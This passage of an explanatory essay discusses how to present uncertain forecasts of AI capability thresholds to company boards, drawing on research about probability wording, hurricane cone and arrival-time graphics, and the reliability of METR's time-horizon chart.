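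Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst quarter of the group, the gap among the officers fell to 5%, and among the better half there was no significant difference. That probably explains why people can be less accurate when they answer in numbers, even though rounding a good forecaster's numbers also reduces accuracy. The tournament's volunteers had made at least 25 forecasts in a year and many had some training, while the officers were answering a one-off survey. Engineers at a company that asks 130 of them for a percentage are more like the officers, so the company would do better to ask a few people who forecast regularly and learn how their forecasts turned out.

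### The story beside the number

Boards usually receive a forecast with an explanation of the evidence, which may matter more than the figure. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, first asked 17 graduate students to read invented reports of terrorist plots that contained no probabilities, and to give the lowest and highest chances they thought reasonable. Some gave ranges like 20–70%, and others put the top of the range at 0.01%.

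He then gave one report to 305 people in Oregon. Some saw a chance of 5% and others 20%, in one of four formats: words, a percentage, a frequency such as "5 out of 100", or a percentage with a range around it. Half also read a description of the evidence. Adding the description raised people's sense of the risk by about as much as moving from 5% to 20%. It also made the analyst seem more knowledgeable and trustworthy, although the stated chance was the same. People given words did not, as a group, react to the difference between the two probabilities. The plain percentage was the only format that both more and less numerate readers used consistently, with and without the description.

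In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) found that more numerate readers made more use of the stated probability, while less numerate readers relied more on the narrative. Slides from Decision Research, the Oregon institute where Dieckmann worked, describe one of the samples as 58 people, 91% of them graduate students. Even in this group, the less numerate readers hardly distinguished between chances of 1%, 5% and 10%. Directors with degrees may therefore still fail to take in a stated probability.

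This is awkward for capability forecasts because a dangerous capability makes a vivid story. A page on how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could push a director towards urgency whether the chance is 5% or 20%, and a dull page about automated research could push them away from it. Ranges may help a little. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which the story seemed to influence readers less when the probability was given as a range instead of a single figure.

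### What readers see inside a range

Readers given only a range must guess how the probability is spread within it. Friedman, Baker and colleagues treated every value as equally likely, which makes the midpoint the natural summary. That is reasonable for a range of probabilities, but it can be badly misleading for a lead time. The eleven equally likely lead times in the earlier example had an 80% interval of 6 to 24 months. A director who assumes that every month in the interval is equally likely will expect a crossing at about 15 months, when the median is 9. If a security upgrade takes nine months, that director will put the chance of a crossing before it is ready at about 23% (10% before month 6, plus a sixth of the 80% inside the interval). The true figure is 45%, because the lead times are concentrated towards the early end of the interval.

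Directors may also choose the part of the range that suits them. Dieckmann suggests this as one reason people reacted unevenly to ranges in the Oregon study, since a pessimist could fix on the high end and someone else on the low end. This explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated. If it holds in a boardroom, a director who wants to protect the budget would hear "24 months", one worried about safety would hear "6", and both could say they were following the forecast.

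Vague words leave even more room for interpretation. Kennedy's advisers gave him a phrase that fitted either view of the invasion. An analyst who wrote "a serious possibility" can later claim to have meant whatever turned out to be right. Adding the one probability that the decision needs addresses both problems. "6 to 24 months, with a 45% chance of a crossing before the upgrade is ready" is much harder to reinterpret than the range alone.

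### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may fear that directors will think less of them for giving a range. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes three online experiments, each with 240 to 300 people, on what happens to an expert's credibility when an event with a 20% chance occurs. In the first, a volcanologist said lava was unlikely to travel 3.5 kilometres, and then it did. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after.

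| What the expert said | Result after the event happened |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | Largest loss of credibility |
| "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" | Larger loss than with the number alone |
| "20% likelihood (unlikely)" | Rated more correct than "unlikely" |
| "20% likelihood" | Smallest loss of credibility |

The later experiments used a flood and a forest fire, and also tested ranges. After the event, an expert who had said "10–30%" kept as much credibility as one who had said "20%", and both kept more than one who had said "unlikely". Narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. Before the event, the format had no consistent effect on credibility.

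Dieckmann and his colleagues got a more favourable result for ranges in 2010. When a forecast had included a range, readers looking back after the outcome tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible. These findings give little support to the fear that a range looks incompetent. However, Jenkins and colleagues cite other work in which people trusted narrower forecasts more, although such forecasts are less likely to contain the outcome. A forecaster who wants to impress a board therefore still has a reason to make the interval too narrow.

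None of these experiments included an expert who claimed to be certain. An expert who says "20%" is already admitting uncertainty, so the experiments show that some ways of admitting it are safer than others, but not whether a confident adviser would have been trusted more at the start. Participants also judged an invented expert only once, whereas directors see the same forecasters every quarter and can check their record, which ought to matter more than the format. The format also changed ratings more than behaviour, with no overall effect on decisions to evacuate or on what people would pay for insurance.

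The order of words and numbers may also matter, because a number in brackets after "unlikely" may come too late to offset the negative word. This is a reason to write "20% (unlikely)" rather than "unlikely (20%)", or to leave the word out. In an experiment reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 people read a mock intelligence assessment. Numerical ranges, with or without accompanying words, conveyed the intended probabilities better than words alone.

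### How finely to state a lead time

A workable rule is to state a lead time in steps that each change the chance of a crossing by about 10 percentage points. The 10th percentile and the median are 40 percentage points apart, so the forecaster can divide the time between them by four and round the result to an ordinary unit such as a month, a quarter or a year. The same calculation works for the time between the median and the 90th percentile.

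| Forecast | Early side | Late side |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 and 24 months | 3 months ÷ 4, so state it to the month | 15 months ÷ 4, so state it to the quarter |
| 2, 6 and 14 years | 4 years ÷ 4, so state it to the year | 8 years ÷ 4, so state it to the nearest two years |

The first forecast, counted from 1 January 2027, would then read: "a 10% chance of a crossing before July 2027, a roughly even chance of one by October 2027, and a 10% chance that it comes after early 2029."

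The choice of 10-point steps is based on the tournament, in which the best forecasters could support about eleven grades of probability and most people far fewer. Finer steps would usually be false precision. Rounding to the nearest 10 points also loses little accuracy, since it moves a forecast by at most 5 points and adds no more than 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, under 2% of the tournament's average of 0.153. For forecasts several years ahead, even 10-point steps may be too fine, because the tournament did not test horizons that long.

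The rule works only if the interval honestly reflects the team's uncertainty. If a team squeezes its range to between 7 and 9 months, with a median of 8, the rule allows it to name a week. Before asking about the week, directors should ask what record of past forecasts justifies so narrow a range.

Probabilities below 10% need different treatment, because rounding 4% to zero would present a small risk as no risk. "Less than 10%" is usually enough, unless the decision depends on the exact value, as it did with the $30 million safeguard. In that case the forecaster should tell the board that the estimate is too close to the break-even point to decide the question. Forecasters should also log their unrounded figures, so that someone can score them later and find out whether the team is accurate enough to justify finer steps.

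The finance committee can still have a date if the forecast is rounded. The board can require a safeguard to be working by 1 July 2027, and that date can be as exact as it needs to be for the budget because it is a commitment by the company, not a forecast of when the capability will arrive.

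## Hurricane cones and arrival-time graphics

The US National Hurricane Center publishes two kinds of map that match the two readings of a capability chart. The cone shows where the centre of a storm may go over the next five days, and the arrival-time graphic shows when dangerous winds may reach each place. Most of the people who rely on these maps have no training in weather or statistics.

### How the Center draws the cone

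Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each position they draw a circle large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's errors over the previous five years in forecasts that far ahead. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the circle's radius for Atlantic storms in 2026 as 25 nautical miles (29 miles) at 12 hours, rising to 200 nautical miles (230 miles) at 120 hours.

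The cone's width comes entirely from past forecast errors, so all the storms in one ocean get circles of the same size for a whole season. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) points out that people more naturally assume the forecasters have fitted the cone to the storm. The fixed width avoids Bernanke's complaint that the Bank of England's committee adjusted its fan charts by judgement, but it also means that erratic and predictable storms get equally wide cones.

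At any given hour, the storm's centre has about a one in three chance of being outside its forecast circle for that hour. The chance that a whole five-day track leaves the cone is different, as the National Hurricane Center explains, because a storm that moves in the expected direction but too slowly can be outside its circle and still inside the cone. A fan chart shows time along the bottom, so progress that is too slow would fall outside the band. If a capability chart has an 80% interval at each date, the chance that scores stay inside it at *every* date is below 80%.

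The cone shows only the likely path of the storm's centre, and leaves out the storm's size, strength, rain and flooding. Hurricane Ian showed the danger of these omissions in 2022. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, recounts that less than 36 hours before landfall the central track pointed to Tampa Bay. Ian, which killed at least 161 people, instead veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers. Its storm surge caused major flooding well outside the cone.

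The central line can also mislead people. Broad and colleagues quote a government study of Florida's 2004 hurricane season, which found that "too many people place undue confidence in the forecast track". Several television stations removed the line from their maps for this reason. Forecasters avoid large changes from one forecast to the next because they don't want to send officials contradictory signals. One told Broad's team that a modest lag was far better than jerking the forecast back and forth. An AI company's forecasters might be tempted to limit changes between board meetings too, but directors would then learn of a break in the trend later.

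### A wider cone taken for a bigger storm

The cone widens because forecast errors grow with time, but many readers think the storm is growing. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed 179 students in Utah either a cone or a set of possible tracks for the same storm. The students saw the storm's starting size or wind speed and estimated what it would be when the storm hit an oil rig marked on the map. Neither display showed how size or wind speed would change, so the best answer was "no change". For rigs on the central path, students who saw the cone gave higher estimates than those who saw the tracks, by 0.7 steps for size and 0.85 steps for wind speed on a nine-step scale.

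Afterwards, 70% of the students who saw the cone agreed that it showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. The cone is meant to show that forecasters become less certain about the path over time, but only 39% of the students who saw it agreed that it showed this, compared with 53% for the tracks.

Padilla and colleagues had seen the same mistake in an earlier experiment with three versions of the cone, including one without the central line and one shaded according to probability. All three made people more likely to think that the storm was growing.

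This mistake is probably less common with a capability chart. A wide shape on a map looks like a wide object, whereas the height of a band on a line chart represents a range of scores. Padilla and colleagues expect summary displays to work best where nobody could mistake their boundaries for physical ones. A director might still think a widening band means that the danger is growing, when it may only mean that the forecasters know less about later dates.

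### The edge taken for a limit

Readers also treat the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, a mistake researchers call the containment effect. Readers of the Bank of England's first inflation chart made the same mistake, and it applies more directly to capability forecasts. A director who mistook the upper edge of the hypothetical chart's band for the fastest possible progress would think the company was safe until July, despite the 10% chance of an earlier crossing.

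*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”* reports the largest survey, in which Evans, Broad and colleagues questioned 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019. In true-or-false questions, 48% thought the cone showed every possible path of the storm's centre, and 48% thought the forecast ruled out damage outside the cone. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

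Those figures may overstate how many people held a firm false belief, because respondents who guessed would get each question wrong half the time. Some respondents also seem to have been careless or confused about the answer scale, since more people said they would be "most worried" by the letter for a tropical depression, the weakest kind of storm on the map, than by the letter for a major hurricane. Still, the survey gives no reason to think that educated readers avoid these mistakes. More than half of the respondents had a degree, and people with more education did slightly worse on some of the questions.

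Experience of hurricanes may not help people read the cone either. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues compared 20 students in Pensacola, Florida, with 22 in Colorado, where there are no hurricanes. About six months earlier, Hurricane Sally had badly damaged Pensacola after a forecast that put the city just outside the cone. For each of a series of imaginary storms, the students decided whether to evacuate a town. When shown the cone, the Florida students evacuated 78% of the towns inside it but 21% of those outside, although the instructions warned them that conditions could be hazardous outside the cone.

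A sharp switch from "evacuate" to "stay" can be reasonable, because someone who has weighed the harms of evacuating and of staying should evacuate above a certain probability and stay below it. But the Florida students switched at the edge of the cone whether it was narrow or wide. This is a problem because a town at the edge of a narrow cone is in more danger, since the same probability is spread over less coastline. The Colorado students evacuated towns beyond the edge. Witt and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have made the Florida students more reluctant to evacuate, so the difference may not be entirely due to how the two groups read the cone.

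Directors who see the same chart every quarter could similarly get into the habit of acting only when the band touches the threshold, whatever the safeguard costs.

### Tracks and moving dots

One alternative is to show many possible tracks instead of a summary of them. Witt and Clegg (2021) tested this in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, where students watched small squares move across a map towards the coast, each along a different possible path. In the first experiment, 15 students marked the stretch of coast they would evacuate, which was about 27 miles longer with the moving squares than with the cone. In the second, students decided whether to evacuate individual towns. They evacuated nearly all the towns in the centre of the forecast with either display, but beyond the cone's edge they evacuated 39% of towns with the squares and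 8% with the cone. That result comes from only eight people, who each made 216 decisions. In a third experiment, static tracks worked about as well as moving ones, so a printed board paper could use static tracks with little loss.

The students were told that evacuating too much or too little was costly, but not how costly. The experiments therefore show that people perceive more danger beyond the cone's edge when they see separate paths, but not that they make better decisions.

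Separate paths can also show a split that a cone hides. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, many of the forecast paths ran up either the east coast or the west coast, but the cone covered the state. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023) found that readers' sense of risk responded to whether the moving icons formed one cluster or two. A capability chart with twenty possible paths could similarly show a fast group in which a new training method works and a slow group in which it fails.

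The drawback is that people give too much weight to individual paths. In another experiment by Padilla and colleagues, 43 students saw a set of tracks and two oil rigs, and chose the rig that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the tracks. Students wrongly chose the outer rig in 304 of 688 trials when a track ran through it, but in only 12 of 688 when a track ran through the inner rig instead. A repeat with 35 students, who could also answer "equal damage", gave a similar result. A director could likewise give too much weight to the one path that crosses a threshold in the month of a planned release, even though the forecasters drew it at random.

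### The 2026 redesign

For the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center (2026) added inland storm watches and warnings to its standard cone graphic, which had previously shown them only for the coast. It also gave all five days of the forecast the same shading. The old graphic used dots for the last two days, and 58% of the Floridians in the survey by Evans and colleagues thought the dotted area showed the storm at its largest.

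The inland warnings may have little effect. Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a test of the new map in Florida and Georgia. People who saw the new map were better than those who saw the old one at finding the areas under a watch, but not those under a warning. They also saw no more risk and were no more likely to say they would protect themselves.

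An experimental version of the cone ran alongside the standard one. It replaces the circles with ellipses that treat errors of timing and direction separately, and that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time instead of 67%. The Center had avoided a much wider cone because more people would be inside it year after year without being hit. But a forecaster there told Henson that, four or five days ahead, most of the error is in how fast the storm moves. Raising the share to 90% therefore makes the cone longer but not much wider. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) invited comments until 30 November.

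The change would also make the cone more consistent with the Center's other products. Its flood maps already show the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. An AI company could likewise use one probability for every "reasonable worst case" on a board page, so that directors don't have to remember what probability each band represents.

### Salting the roads

The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues tested whether ordinary people make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, describes the method. Participants have a limited budget and see a series of forecasts, deciding each time whether to pay to salt the roads. If they don't and the temperature falls below freezing, they face a large penalty. As with the $30 million safeguard, salting is worth paying for even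 when the chance of needing it is fairly low.

The most common mistake among people who saw only a forecast temperature was not salting roads when they should have. People who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. Their advantage grew as the forecasts became less accurate, which is encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities a year or two ahead.

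People who saw the temperature and a recommendation made no better decisions than people who saw only the temperature, but a recommendation with a probability improved decisions. A paper in which management asks the board to approve a safeguard, without giving the chance that the company will need it, resembles the recommendation without a probability. The comparison is loose, though, because participants made many small decisions of the same kind, while a board may make this one only once or twice.

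In three further experiments, Grounds found that more numerate people made better decisions with numerical forecasts. No group did substantially worse with the numbers than without them, so a company has little reason to withhold them from less numerate directors.

Uncertainty is easier to misread when it is drawn than when it is written down. Padilla and colleagues cite several studies in which people misread simple error bars. In one, by Savelli and Joslyn (2013), some readers took the ends of a bar around a forecast temperature for the day's high and low, when the bar showed the range of possible values for a single temperature. A director could similarly mistake a lead time drawn as a bar from month 6 to month 24 for a gradual change that starts in month 6 and finishes in month 24, and conclude that there will be time to react once it begins. A sentence beside the bar can prevent this: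 "The crossing will happen at one point in time, with an 80% chance that it falls between these dates."

### When will the winds arrive?

People preparing for a hurricane need to know when they must be finished, and the cone is a poor guide to this. Preparations usually become too difficult or dangerous once tropical-storm-force winds (39 miles an hour or more) set in. Many officials used to work out the arrival time from the central forecast alone, so they risked running out of time if the storm sped up or grew. The National Weather Service (2018) therefore introduced maps of arrival times for that year's season. The National Hurricane Center had tested the designs on emergency managers and broadcasters in interviews, focus groups and surveys.

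To make the maps, a computer generates 1,000 plausible versions of the storm from the official forecast and its past errors. The National Hurricane Center's *Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics* (2019) defines two times for each place:

- The *earliest reasonable* arrival time is the time before which there is no more than a 10% chance that the winds will begin.
- The *most likely* arrival time is the time at which the winds are equally likely to begin before or after.

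The Center's main map shows the earliest reasonable arrival time, which it recommends for people with a low tolerance for risk. The other map shows the most likely arrival time. People who plan to finish their preparations by then have an even chance of being caught unprepared, so this map is for those willing to accept that risk.

The early date makes sense when being late costs much more than being early. Suppose a finished safeguard costs $1 million for each month it stands idle, and each month without one after a crossing costs $9 million. If the company aims for the date by which a crossing has a 10% chance of happening, finishing a month later would save $1 million nine times out of ten and cost $9 million one time in ten. The savings and costs balance on average, so that date is the cheapest. The even-odds date would be cheapest only if a month too late cost the same as a month too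 early.

The National Hurricane Center illustrated the maps with Hurricane Matthew, which approached West Palm Beach, Florida, in October 2016. The table lists the Center's times for Matthew beside the eleven equally likely lead times from the earlier example.

| | Chance of an earlier arrival | Hurricane Matthew | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest reasonable | about 10% | 12 am, 6 October | July 2027 |
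| "Most likely" | about 50% | 2 pm, 6 October | October 2027 |
| Actual | | 5 pm, 6 October | |

A household that was ready by midnight had 17 hours to spare. The early time could still have been right, since the winds should arrive after it nine times out of ten. Directors who pay for a safeguard by July and see no crossing until the following spring may feel that the forecasters misled them, so it is worth telling them beforehand that the crossing usually comes after the early date.

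### Two dates for a capability threshold

A board page could use the pair of dates almost unchanged, with the early date as the deadline for safeguards and the later one as a reasonable basis for plans that can easily change. Giving both may also make directors less likely to anchor on a single date, though the Center's page reports no experiment testing this.

The labels need changing, however. "Most likely" normally means the mode, but the Center defines it as the median, and in the eleven lead times the mode is July, the same as the early date. "Even-odds date" would be clearer. "Earliest reasonable" could lead directors to think an earlier crossing is impossible, just as readers think a storm cannot go outside the cone, so the 10% chance of an earlier crossing must be stated in the same sentence.

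A threshold that models may never cross also needs a third number, the total chance that they cross it within the forecast period. The Center shows arrival times wherever the chance of tropical-storm-force winds within five days is at least 5%. A town with a 7% chance can therefore have an earliest reasonable time even though its total chance is below 10%. The times seem to describe when the winds would arrive if they arrive at all. One version of the map also shows the total chance, in colour beneath the times.

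Suppose a company's forecasters estimate a 60% chance of a crossing within three years, and calculate the even-odds date only from the cases in which a crossing happens. The overall chance of a crossing by that date is then 30%. The company should either include the cases without a crossing when it calculates both dates, or print the 60% chance next to the dates.

The Center also states times less precisely the further away they are, using six-hour steps for the first day and twelve-hour steps after that. Stating an early lead time to the month and a late one to the quarter follows the same principle.

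### Decades of scored forecasts

Hurricane forecasters have a long record of checked forecasts behind their 10%, which AI forecasters lack. They have made 24-hour track forecasts since 1954 and three-day forecasts since 1964. During a storm, they issue a new forecast every six hours and know within five days how far off it was. A company that forecasts crossing a capability threshold in 24 months may wait two years for one result, and by then its models and methods will have changed.

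Some things remain hard to predict even with a long record. When Broad and colleagues wrote in 2007, three-day forecasts of a hurricane's track had become as accurate as two-day forecasts were in the late 1980s, but its strength was still hard to forecast, partly because a weak hurricane can become a major one in a few hours. A sudden jump in AI capability would be similarly hard to forecast, and there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

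Hurricanes are also easy to observe. Satellites and aircraft track the storm, and instruments on the ground record when the wind reaches 39 miles an hour. No instrument records when AI crosses a capability threshold, so before a company gives its board an earliest reasonable date, it has to write down which test results would count as crossing it. Otherwise, directors could reach the date and not know whether the forecast had come true.

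## METR's time-horizon chart

If directors have seen only one chart of AI progress, it is probably METR's, which plots AI models by release date against the length of task they can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the case for taking AI seriously through METR's measure. The chart seems to need no explanation because its vertical axis is in minutes and hours, but most readers misunderstand what those hours measure.

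METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

### How METR makes one point

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people take 3, 6 and 12 hours, the geometric mean is 6 hours and the ordinary average is 7. When a task has no usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI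 time horizons*, report that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks.

The model then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

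Suppose a model passes 78% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two results has an h of about 8 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 2 hours | 70% |
| 4 hours | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 40% |
| 32 hours | 30% |

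METR's chart would show this model as a single point at eight hours. A director who sees only that point can't tell that the model fails more than 10% of 15-minute tasks.

### Why eight hours is not a day's work

The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate. For 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 48 minutes in this example. If a board wants the model to succeed four times out of five, the relevant tasks are therefore those that take a person under an hour. The example is realistic, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

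A day's work may also consist of eight separate one-hour jobs. If the model has a 78% chance of success on each and its failures are independent, it has about a 14% chance of getting all eight right. METR points out that a task may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. It also says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

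The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of completing every eight-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

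The tasks are also more self-contained than office work, with clearer instructions and results that a program can check. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so an eight-hour task might take an experienced employee much less than a day. Most of the tasks involve software. When METR's researchers applied the method to other fields, they found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

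A board worried about danger has to look at the lower success rates on the curve. Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need it to be reliable, as long as failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. In the example, the model has a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 80 hours. That is a hundred times the 80% horizon, and either figure could be a reasonable answer to a director who asks how capable the model is. The 20% figure is weak evidence, though, because METR fits one curve to all the tasks and has few long tasks for checking the curve's lower end.

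### How wide are the intervals?

METR's older task set, which it used until November 2026, has about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest task takes one second and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. METR calculates an interval by repeatedly drawing families, tasks and attempts at random from the set and recalculating the horizon each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. It often ran from half the estimated horizon to double it, and it widened as models approached the limit of what the tasks could measure.

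| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval for this one model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which equals about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

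Only 5 of the 228 tasks used to measure the Mythos model take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but within weeks its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were passing most of it. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. A director who sees a point at 20 hours on an older copy of the chart should take it to mean that the model's time horizon is probably long, but that METR can't say how long.

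Readers often skip these intervals. One of the measure's creators wrote for METR that people overstate its precision, and that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable, because a task set that is too easy raises both horizons. Even so, he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

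### The analyst's choices

The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the set. It doesn't account for most of the analyst's choices, and in March 2026 METR published a study of how much those choices affect the results. Shortly before that, METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

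| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% for recent models | Rises by up to 100% |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | Falls from 12 to 9 hours for Opus 4.6 | Almost doubles, to over 2 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Falls from 12 to about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 | Falls for most recent models |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | Falls by roughly 25–40% for Opus 4.6 | Rises by perhaps 20% |

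In the second row, giving a model more passes lowers its 50% horizon, a surprising result that comes from the shape of the curve. A logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve falls to 80% at shorter tasks and to 50% at longer ones. Removing those failures steepens the curve, which raises the 80% horizon and lowers the 50% horizon.

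METR's analyst felt least sure about errors in task length. He found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the length measured by timing people, and that timing a single person was not much more accurate. The longest tasks in any set are likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated, which would make the best models' time horizons too long. His method could not rule out any reduction in those horizons from zero to 60%.

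Another correction would raise the horizons instead. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, although someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failures, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Both arguments are sensible, so a director has good reason to treat the published figure as rough, but not to adjust it up or down.

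### The November 2026 task set

On 20 November, METR released new results that include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

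These results partly address the complaint about too few long tasks, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates, since few companies could afford to have several engineers spend a week or more on each task just to time them. Many of the errors will cancel out if they are random, but if experts tend to overestimate how long big projects take, every recent model will look more capable than it is.

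METR also added tasks with no simple right answer. In one, models designed tests of AI, which METR's staff then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

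The weaker results may matter more to a board. Deciding which experiment to run is a large part of AI research, so a company whose threshold concerns automated research can't tell from coding tasks alone how close it is to that threshold. But there are too few judgement tasks to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

### One trend or several?

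One of the measure's creators has written that the slope of the chart matters more than any single point, and the slope has held up better. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

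An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that the same points fit both a steady trend that sped up once, around 2024, and one that keeps speeding up. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January 2026 results, estimated the recent pace at tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the method behind the gains took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year means doubling every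 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no slowdown so far. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, a year of growth would give about 130 hours at the old pace, about 400 at the new one, and more than 400 if the pace is still rising.

METR replies that an exponential curve, which means steady doubling, fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. It also rejects fitting a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. That argument is sound, but it also means the chart could not show a levelling-off before it began. One of the measure's creators acknowledges the opposite risk, saying there is a good case that growth will eventually become faster than exponential but few data on how much faster.

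### Are the 80% horizons too long?

Directors who distrust a 50% success rate may feel safe with the 80% horizon. METR's March study suggests that the 80% horizon is, if anything, too short for METR's own tasks. The objection to relying on it is that those tasks are a poor guide to real jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. He put the time horizon for real work, at an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected.

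The comparison is less direct than it sounds because METR had not measured 80% horizons for those models. Naam inferred them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Some of the jobs that staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But METR agrees about the direction. It reports that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI has reported the same kind of gap.

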